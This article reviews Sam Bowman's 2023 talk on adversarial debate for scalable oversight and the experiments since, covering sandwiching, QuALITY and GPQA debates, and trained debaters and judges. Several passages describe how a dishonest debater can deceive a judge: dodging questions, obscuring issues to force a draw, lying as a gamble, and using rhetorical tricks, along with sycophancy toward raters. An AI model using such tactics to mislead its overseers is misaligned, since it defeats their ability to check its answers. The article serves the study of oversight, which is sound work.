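# Sam Bowman's 2023 talk on adversarial scalable oversight for truthfulness

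## What Bowman proposed, and why

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising an AI system on tasks where it knows or can do more than its supervisor. In one approach, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person who could not have answered it alone decides which is right. Sam Bowman (2023) set out a version of debate in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk at the Alignment Workshop in New Orleans, a meeting of machine-learning researchers hosted by the research organisation FAR AI. Bowman worked at both New York University and the AI company Anthropic, and the talk, labelled "Work in Progress" on its title slide, drew on experiments still under way at both.

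FAR AI's page for the talk dates it 9 December 2023, which is probably wrong. Tan (2024), in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, writes that the workshop took place on 10 and 11 December, just before the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. FAR AI's event page, *New Orleans Alignment Workshop*, lists the same two days at the top but dates nearly every session the 9th, so those session dates are weak evidence of when anyone spoke.

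### The aim

Bowman wanted a method for using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. Bowman cared more about being able to trust the answers than about answering every such question. The talk's example was finding a drug for a new disease. A model that has been trained on more of the literature than any person could read might propose good candidate molecules, but its proposals are close to useless if it is unreliable and nobody knows why it makes them.

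Bowman's first reason was usefulness. His second was that many of the worst scenarios involving autonomous, deliberately deceptive AI systems depend on the system persuading someone of something untrue, and a reliable way to find out what a model takes to be true would leave fewer opportunities for that. His third concerned training. Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. Raters who cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one will reward plausibility, and models also learn to echo their raters' opinions, a tendency called sycophancy. Bowman thought it would help to know how a model understands a situation before giving it feedback.

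The second reason is the hardest for any method to address. A laboratory can test a list of molecules afterwards, but a deceptive system has a strong incentive to lie where checking is weakest.

### Sandwiching

A method for questions that nobody can answer is hard to test, because nobody can check the answers. Cotra (2021) suggested a way around this, called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. For example, people who cannot program might try to get a coding model to perform as well as it does after expert engineers have trained it. People who speak only English might try to do the same for translation into French, using only a dictionary.

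In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the suggestion into an experimental design and ran a first simple trial of it. The non-experts may use the model however they like, but they may not get help from experts, including from anything experts have written on the subject. For example, laypeople trying to get sound medical advice from a model could not consult a clinician or a medical journal. The experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did. If a technique repeatedly passes this test, researchers have some reason to trust it where no experts exist to judge the results.

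Bowman and colleagues name debate as one candidate technique for such tests. Debate is suitable because a debater on the wrong side has to argue as well as it can for a false answer. Even a normally helpful model therefore gives the non-experts the practice they need against capable misbehaviour.

### How a debate runs

Each debate starts from a question with two possible answers, such as the talk's toy example of whether turtles are bad. A human judge picks between them after extensive practice on questions whose answers the experimenters already know. The experimenters tell the judge after each question whether the choice was right. This conflicts somewhat with the rules of sandwiching, since such feedback is a form of expert help. Experimenters can address this by giving feedback only in subjects where people can check the answers, then testing the judge on a subject where they gave none.

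Two AI debaters, usually copies of the same language model, each get one of the answers to defend. They need to have information the judge lacks or be more skilled in the subject. Otherwise, the judge would have no reason to listen to them.

The judge gives a verdict as a probability, which sets the debaters' rewards in training. In Bowman's example, the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, so debater A gets a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it reward, so both debaters become better advocates. Neither is rewarded directly for being right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already considered graded scores in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the paper from which this line of work descends. If only winning counts, a debater who is behind will gamble, for example by lying, much as a losing Go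 player starts a large fight. A graded score penalises gambles that make the average result worse.

Debaters who train only to win might make things up, so Bowman proposed requiring them to back factual claims with evidence the judge can check, such as a link to a scientific paper or code the judge can run. The proposal depends heavily on this requirement. As Irving and colleagues observed, debating whether a coin came up heads is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

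The judge and debaters talk without a set format, and at the end the judge may decline to decide. Bowman thinks the judge should say 50–50 if debater A has not given fully satisfactory reasons why the answer must be A, even if A was clear and cooperative and met every point that B raised. He described the aim as precision over recall, which means caring more about the share of verdicts that are right than about the share of questions that get a verdict. By that standard, a system that decides 40 questions out of 100 and gets all 40 right is better than one that decides all 100 and gets 85 right.

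Bowman expected successful debates to come close to proofs, and therefore to be long and expensive. Bowman meant the method as a last resort, for verifying safety or checking that cheaper methods of getting truthful answers work, and did not expect ordinary users to judge debates. Once training has converged, a simulated judge or the debaters alone should in theory do just as well, so the human judge can be reserved for cases that need the highest reliability.

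### Why both a strict judge and an opponent

Bowman admitted that the design is a little redundant. If the judge accepts only complete arguments, one AI system should in principle be enough, because it can produce something like a proof for the judge to verify. But this works only if the judge never misses a bad step, and Bowman was unwilling to rely on human reasoning that much. An opponent with an incentive to find bad steps makes a miss less likely.

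The opponent is not enough either. Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the workshop's keynote speaker, asked what happens when both debaters lack the right theory, so that A's wrong argument looks fine and B has no reply to it. Bowman answered that the judge must then catch the problem by checking the sources and the logic, rather than going by which side seems to be doing better. So the judge remains the main protection, and the opponent is there because judges are fallible. The opponent also depends on the judge, because a correct objection helps only if the judge can see that it is correct.

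### What changed from the 2018 proposal

In the game Irving and colleagues described, two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply attacks one point, an agent who switches to a new argument loses, and the debate follows a single path through the tree of everything the two might have said.

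In theory, this narrowing greatly extends what a judge can settle. For example, Alice and Bob might debate how many primes lie below some huge number, which is far too many for anyone to count. Alice states the total for the whole range and the total for its lower half, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the first total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime, yet Alice cannot lie about the total and beat a competent Bob. In the formal version of the argument, ideal debaters allow a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks to settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

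Bowman and Tamera Lanham, a colleague at Anthropic, abandoned most of this. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, quotes the main features of their draft agenda. The agenda imposes no structure on the debate. The debaters train by self-play, in which one model argues both sides, and learn what convinces the judge, while the judge learns which norms of argument lead to accurate verdicts. The judge weighs the entire argument, in one continuous transcript, rather than basing the verdict on a single crux. Bowman and Lanham expected this to make the process less brittle, and accepted that some questions would take extreme effort to resolve and others would perhaps be impossible. Counting the primes, for example, would become impossible, since the full argument for the total is the count itself.

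Under the newer agenda, a debate can also end unresolved, in which case the judge withholds a confident verdict. The 2018 paper had a partial equivalent, in which an agent could win by successfully arguing that the question was too hard to settle, but the newer agenda doesn't require either debater to make that case.

The structure that Bowman and Lanham removed was meant to fix problems with free-text debate. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described trials at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people played every role. In free-text debates, the dishonest side dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the conversation away from its weak points. Even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not decide reliably. The team therefore made debaters pick one disputed claim at a time and argue about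 it, and the last and narrowest round decided the whole debate.

Bowman and Lanham were counting on long training to teach judges to see through evasion, and the 2019 trials do not settle whether it can. Letting judges leave a debate undecided helps in one way, because a debater who dodges everything can hope for a draw at best. But a debater with the wrong answer does better if the judge stays at 50–50 than if the judge confidently rules against it, so the reward that trains it to argue can also train it to obscure the issue.

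### Peer review or a criminal trial

During questions, an audience member objected that people who want the truth don't usually seek it this way. The questioner gave the example of peer review, where an author defends a claim they believe and the reviewer plays devil's advocate up to a point without having to argue for a falsehood, and asked whether AI systems could train that way instead.

Bowman replied that peer review works because we can usually assume that people who choose to argue for a claim believe it. We should not assume this of a language model. If we ask a model to pick the correct side, it may not pick the one its own evidence best supports, and its motives may be quite alien. The situation is closer to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect and people do rely on adversarial argument. Bowman partly conceded the point, and expected debates over open-ended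 questions to leave models more freedom to choose which version of a claim to defend.

In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues already let both agents choose their answers, even the same answer, and considered it an advantage that neither agent has to lie. They advised against also rewarding both agents for honesty, because nobody has an independent test of honesty and two agents with a shared reward could settle on lies that agree with each other.

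Later evidence on how models choose sides when free to do so mostly supports Bowman. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) established what a model believed, gave it a judge whose persona tended to hold the opposite view, and asked which side it preferred to defend. Models tended to choose the judge's side, so their choice was a poor guide to their beliefs, as Bowman had warned. But the same experiments also give the objector some support, because models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, which means that assigning sides does not produce an even contest.

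Jiang, Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the objector's alternative in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a paper for a July 2026 machine-learning conference. They had two strong models answer expert-level questions separately and kept the 620 cases in which the models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the collaborative condition, which they call disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux of their disagreement, and each could keep its answer or switch to the other's. A much weaker model then read the transcript and gave a final answer.

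| Source of the final answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge with no help | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading each model's separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger of the two models, with no judge | 64.6% |

Debate did badly here. Its 49.2% is what a coin toss between one right and one wrong answer would give, and the judges did better when the two models never interacted. The winning method left the judge with almost nothing to decide, because the two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and the judge then adopted the agreed answer in 605 cases out of 607. Its score of 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the two models persuade each other of the right answer, and always taking the stronger model's answer would have done slightly better. The winning method's advantage also depended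 on having a weak judge. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with one of the two pairs of models, debate came out ahead by about three points.

The study is only slightly relevant to Bowman's protocol, because its debaters had no training in debate and its judges were small models with none of the practice that Bowman considered essential. It is even less relevant to the comparison with a criminal trial, since Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they accept that a dishonest model would undermine either format. Their result is good evidence that cooperative models should be free to change their minds, but Bowman wanted an adversarial process because nobody could yet tell whether a model was cooperative.

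## Experiments with human judges

Most of the evidence in Bowman's talk came from one reading test, which Pang, Parrish and colleagues from his group at New York University describe in *QuALITY* (2021). It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of several thousand words. They tried each question on two groups of people. One group read the text without a time limit. The other had 40 seconds to skim it or search for keywords, then five more seconds to choose among four answers. About half the questions count as hard, meaning that most of the timed group got them wrong. When three new readers without a time limit voted, the majority was right on 93.5% of a sample of questions, and on 89.1% of the hard ones.

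Researchers can easily create a gap in expertise by showing the story to the debaters and hiding it from the judge, who sees only arguments and short quotations. The story is an obscure piece of fiction, so general knowledge doesn't help the judge much, but the researchers know the right answer. The gap is limited because the debaters know something the judge doesn't but don't have to reason any better. It also shrinks as the debaters quote more of the story. Bowman pointed out that if they keep quoting, they will eventually have quoted all of it, and the judge can then read the story and ignore their arguments.

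### An unreliable assistant, without debate

In the first sandwiching trial, which Bowman and colleagues ran in 2022, participants answered 100 questions with the help of an AI assistant that often made mistakes. They could chat with the assistant however they liked, and there were no debaters. Some participants worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Others worked on QuALITY, which asks questions about a story, and had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

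| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of people with the assistant | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimate | 90% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant beat both the model and their own unaided scores, but each of the two tests had only five participants. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each test because these two scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model. The exclusions are defensible because sandwiching requires people who are worse at the task than the model, but they also removed the two people the assistant was least likely to help.

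Help from the assistant also increased average confidence, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. When the group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. This overconfidence occurred with an assistant that was meant to be helpful, unlike a debater arguing for the wrong answer.

### Written arguments that did not help

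In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers to a QuALITY question. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus for every judge who chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if the answer was wrong.

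The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the whole story on screen, long enough to search it but not to read it. Depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, accuracy was between 62.5% and 70.2% with the story alone, between 72.3% and 74.0% when judges also had both sides' quotations, and between 67.7% and 71.7% when they had the story, quotations and arguments. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments didn't improve it further. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them.

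The writers had not seen each other's work, so nobody pointed out the false claims. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments. They kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges, who had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. The scoring made it worthwhile to abstain when less than 60% sure, a threshold later raised to 75%.

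| What judges saw, and when abstaining paid | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only, below 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments, below 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations only, below 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments, below 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Again the arguments made no significant difference. Among judges who saw arguments, the stricter incentive raised the share of verdicts that were right from 78% to 83%, and the judges abstained on about one question in five. Bowman wanted to trade recall for precision in this way, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

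### Live debates between people

The talk's main result came from a third design. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge completely, let the judge question the debaters, and let the debate run for as long as the judge wanted. They suspected that these changes explained why debate helped this time, but did not test them separately.

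The 19 participants took turns as judges and debaters. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student. In each debate, one side defended the right answer to a hard QuALITY question and the other defended the most tempting wrong answer. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

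For comparison, Michael and colleagues used consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The consultant gets twice the space per turn, so the judge receives as much text per round as in a debate.

Judges competed on a leaderboard for the best average score. The score for each session was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

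where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50–50 and stops at once scores −1. A judge who continues three times and then gives the right answer 90% scores −0.15 − 0.15, or about −0.30. If that 90% goes to the wrong answer, p is only 0.1 and the score is about −3.47. A judge who always continues three times and then says 90% must therefore be right about 78% of the time to beat someone who never reads a word. The formula also rewards candour, since judges maximise their expected score by reporting what they actually believe.

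| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debates between people than in consultancies with a person (p = 0.04, meaning that a gap this large would arise about 4% of the time if the formats were equally good). The debates were also 68% as long as the consultancies. Human debate was the only format in which the average judge scored higher than an immediate 50–50 guess would have. In consultancies, people defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

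Consultancy is a pessimistic baseline, because a real chatbot would usually be right more than half of the time. A more serious problem is that no judge saw the quotations without the arguments, even though quotations alone had produced all of the improvement in the one-turn study. There is some indirect evidence that the arguments mattered here, since consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%) and their judges still did worse. But a consultant's quotations all come from one side, which might also explain the difference.

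### Errors, and confident errors

Michael and colleagues examined the sessions that judges got wrong, allowing more than one cause for each. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before any rebuttals. In 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately. Requiring an extra round would easily address the last two problems. The most common cause of failed consultancies, at 52%, was that the judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Each format had only about 25 failures, so these percentages are rough.

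Some failures were unavoidable because the questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Michael and colleagues estimated that even perfect judging would reach only about 92.5% accuracy.

Bowman told the workshop that judges confidently chose the wrong answer on "6% or 7%" of the questions. In the paper, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time and wrong 12% of the time. Bowman's figure is a share of all debates, while the paper's is a share of confident verdicts. Assuming Bowman meant the same level of confidence, the two figures agree if judges reached it in somewhat more than half of the debates.

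The 12% error rate among verdicts given with at least 95% confidence matters more for Bowman's purpose, which was to make confident verdicts trustworthy. Such verdicts should be wrong at most 5% of the time. Discarding all the less confident verdicts raised accuracy only from 84% to 88%.

### Two weak points in the comparison

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

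Michael and colleagues took this as a sign that debate improves as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy gets worse. People did score higher than GPT-4 in debate and lower in consultancy, but the GPT-4 results did not differ significantly from either human result, and two levels of skill are weak evidence of a trend. Whether debate improves with skill matters because the argument for debate depends on what happens when the debaters are better than people.

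The data collection was also uneven. Michael and colleagues began human debates in February 2023, devised consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the participants changed over those months. When they adjusted for differences between judges, debate's advantage over consultancy remained barely significant (p = 0.0487). That adjustment cannot remove every difference, because participants were already experienced with debates while they were still learning how to handle a consultant, which may have widened the gap.

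### Untrained judges and a stronger debater

A larger and more recent test used judges with no training. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed 507 human judgments across five experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate. The claims covered ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each participant chose between two statements, read three rounds of short arguments and chose again.

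Of the 92 judges asked about the claim they had seen debated, 41.3% were right before the debate and 57.6% were right after it (p = 0.028). Nineteen switched from wrong to right, and four switched the other way. With consultancy, the accuracy of 80 judges went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

Another 89 judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one. For example, they might read about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, then say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, which was not significantly better than chance.

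The switches are good evidence that debate corrected some mistakes, but the judges were still unreliable. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points, so even their final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Confident judges were only somewhat more accurate. When Carro and colleagues pooled these judges with others who had read debates before a group discussion, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

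### Why 58% and not 84%?

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by about seven percentage points, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

| | Michael and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
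|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | People | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Evidence | Verified quotations | Cited sources | The debaters' word |
| Could judges question the debaters? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Debates per judge | About 8 | About 9 | 1 |
| Accuracy before debate | About 50%, by design | 63.2% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy after debate | 84% | 70.1% | 57.6% |

None of these studies varied one difference while holding the others fixed, so any explanation of the gap is conjecture. Mistaken starting beliefs can account for only part of it. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who began with a false belief about the general subject rose from 20% to 44%, but those who began with a true one reached only 70%. AI debaters don't fully explain the gap either, since judges reached 78% with GPT-4's debates in the 2023 study, although Claude Opus 4.5 may be much better at lying.

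The lack of checkable evidence is probably more important. In one debate about supersonic flight, the first debater pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. The second replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist. The experimenters had told judges not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde could only guess which debater was lying. Bowman's protocol requires evidence to avoid this problem. But Rahman and colleagues' debaters cited sources and answered questions, and their judges still reached only 70%, so the lack of evidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

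Training may also explain the difference in results. Michael and colleagues' participants worked several hours a week for several months, learned the right answer after every debate and met to discuss what had gone wrong. Carro and colleagues' judges saw one debate each. People with so little practice can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved such judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

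However, there is little direct evidence that practice improves judging. Judges in the one-turn study learned the right answer after every question, but those who completed at least 50 questions improved by only about four points. In the 2022 trial with the AI assistant, accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work. Both involved far less coaching than the 2023 debates, so longer training may still work. The top half of the 2023 judges were right in at least 90% of their debates, but most of the judges were competitive debaters and may have been better from the start. Bowman's plan for a small group of heavily trained judges would benefit whether the 2023 judges' skill came from training or prior ability, but it can rely on teaching judges to overcome their weaknesses only if training works.

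## Experiments that train or test AI debaters

People wrote the arguments behind the talk's main result, but Bowman's proposal depends on AIs trained to debate well. He also previewed a first attempt to train such debaters, which Ansh Radhakrishnan ran at Anthropic with Claude 2, a 2023 version of the company's chatbot.

### The Claude 2 experiment

Radhakrishnan describes the set-up in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. As in the 2023 debates between people, the questions came from QuALITY and only the debaters could read the story. Each debater wrote one long argument without seeing the other's, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. A program checked every quotation against the story, and the judge was told to trust only those that matched.

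The judge and the debaters began as versions of Claude 2 and trained in parallel on 1,586 questions. The judge learned from the correct answers, which the debaters never saw. The debaters trained by self-play, and each debater's reward was the judge's logit for its answer minus the logit for its opponent's. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds. When the judge is 75% confident in answer A, the odds are 3 to 1, so debater A receives ln 3, or about +1.10, and debater B receives −1.10. At 50% both receive 0. At 99% debater A receives about +4.60, so a debater still gains a lot by making an already confident judge more confident.

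Radhakrishnan tested the judge on 500 questions that the models had not trained on. For comparison, a second judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments.

| Training step | Judge with arguments | Judge without arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The second judge did not improve, so the first probably learned to weigh arguments and not just to guess better from the wording of the questions. This supports Bowman's plan to train judges, at least when the judge is a model.

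The debaters improved too. Bowman put their gain at about 100 points of Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses. A debater who is D points ahead of an opponent should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

which is 64% for a lead of 100 points.

Bowman concluded in his slides that the whole system got better at finding the truth even as the dishonest debater became more effective. Both things happened, but the debaters' improvement does not explain the judge's. The table shows accuracy at three stages of the judge's training, averaged over weaker and stronger debaters, so the rise from 73.1% to 77.7% comes from training the judge. When Radhakrishnan compared debaters of different strengths with the same judge, stronger debaters had no strong effect on accuracy. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were not yet capable enough to show one.

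This matters because developers can't train a judge on questions whose answers nobody knows. On those questions, they can only keep training the debaters, so debate is useful only if that training makes the judge's verdicts more accurate, or at least no worse.

### Stronger debaters in front of the same judge

Two months after the talk, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the effect that Radhakrishnan had not found. Bowman and Radhakrishnan were among its co-authors. The researchers made debaters more persuasive without training them, mainly through best-of-N sampling, which generates N arguments and keeps the one that a model acting as judge finds most convincing. In a tournament on QuALITY between 20 debaters built from four language models, debaters with higher Elo ratings led the same judge to more accurate verdicts,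 while more persuasive consultants led it to less accurate ones.

| Help the judge received | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The human results also support Bowman's preference for precision over recall. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and the judges were right on 94% of them. But letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy, which weakens the suggestion that questioning explained why the 2023 debates between people succeeded.

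Julian Michael, who led those 2023 experiments, later criticised the comparison that used an AI judge. In his FAR AI talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) called Khan and colleagues' judge "way too exploitable by consultancy" because it accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. A judge that always did so would score exactly 50%, since half of the consultants defend the wrong answer. The AI judge's 54% therefore mostly reflects this tendency, and debate's 22-point lead over consultancy is inflated. The criticism does not affect the ten-point lead with human judges.

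In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael dealt with this problem by training the judge first. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on verdicts from earlier experiments with human judges, which made it less gullible and its confidence more realistic. They then left the judge unchanged while training debaters based on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. On 433 QuALITY questions, the fully trained debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants did not raise it. This is better evidence for the talk's claim than the Claude 2 experiment, because only the debaters changed.

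Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's work, and 68% after hearing one consultant. Arnesen and colleagues also found that debates with one turn per side worked as well as debates with two. Training did lead debaters to use more evidence, and by the end they quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. So on QuALITY, debate may help mainly by getting each side to find the best passages, and much less by exposing bad reasoning.

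That would explain why the benefit shrinks when there is no hidden story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate at Google DeepMind on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy throughout. It also beat the harder baseline of the judge working alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, except with the weakest judge. Without a hidden text, the two most relevant judges gained little or nothing from debate, and a judge as capable as the debaters did worse with it than alone. Stronger debaters improved accuracy only slightly. Kenton and colleagues did not train their debaters or judges, so training might still produce larger gains.

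### Can AI judges stand in for people?

Training requires far more verdicts than people can give, so most of these experiments used AI judges. Bowman expected them to be a good proxy for humans during training, but the evidence since then is mixed. Khan and colleagues' human and AI judges ranked the formats in the same order, though people were more accurate in all of them. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, debate corrected some people's mistakes but had no comparable benefit for most AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. These two judges had much less room to improve than the people, who began at 41%. Even so, a developer could not assume from such results that arguments that help an AI judge will help a person, or the reverse.

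### A harder test: GPQA

Bowman wanted to test debate on questions where even careful judges with plenty of resources would have to rely on the debaters. QuALITY does not meet this condition, since anyone can answer its questions by reading the story. Bowman therefore proposed using GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of questions that David Rein, Bowman and colleagues at New York University had just published.

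People with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry wrote the questions. Other experts in the same subfield checked that they could be answered, and skilled people from other fields attempted them with unrestricted web access. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the results for the full set of 448 questions, each with four possible answers. Experts were right 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting errors they later identified. Non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and scored only 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

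In 2023, GPT-4 with web search scored 39% on GPQA. A debater based on it would have been barely more accurate than the non-expert it was meant to help, so Bowman said full demonstrations on the benchmark would have to wait for better models.

Those models now exist. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a public ranking of models on a 198-question subset, was 95.45% on 1 September 2026. Vals AI no longer tests new models on it because scores have saturated. The subset contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the score is not directly comparable with the experts' 65%. Even so, a model can now clearly know much more than a non-expert judge.

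Later experiments have tested parts of what Bowman had in mind. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues included GPQA among their nine tasks, but they used AI models as judges. Michael described their results on GPQA without a hidden text as not positive. Carro and colleagues used human judges and a much stronger debater, but wrote their own questions. GPQA would also test Bowman's rule that debaters must support their claims with evidence the judge can check. According to Bowman's slides, GPQA questions generally depend on practical expertise that people do not usually write down, so a debater with the right answer may have nothing to cite.

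### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Two studies from 2026 examined tasks where the debaters have more skill than the judge, rather than access to a text the judge can't see. In both, one model, the proposer, writes its own solution to a problem. A second, the critic, assesses the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. Unlike in Bowman's format, neither debater has to defend an answer that the experimenters chose.

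In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried this, without any training, on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution. In the baseline, the proposer argued for its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer form of consultancy, because the consultant does not have to defend an answer it would reject. They measured the judge by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. They also read samples of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had checked the claims for itself.

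| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked claims, without critic | Judge checked claims, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

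The first three gains are statistically significant, though the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairs, the rate at which the judge approved incorrect solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This improvement is useful for training, where approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

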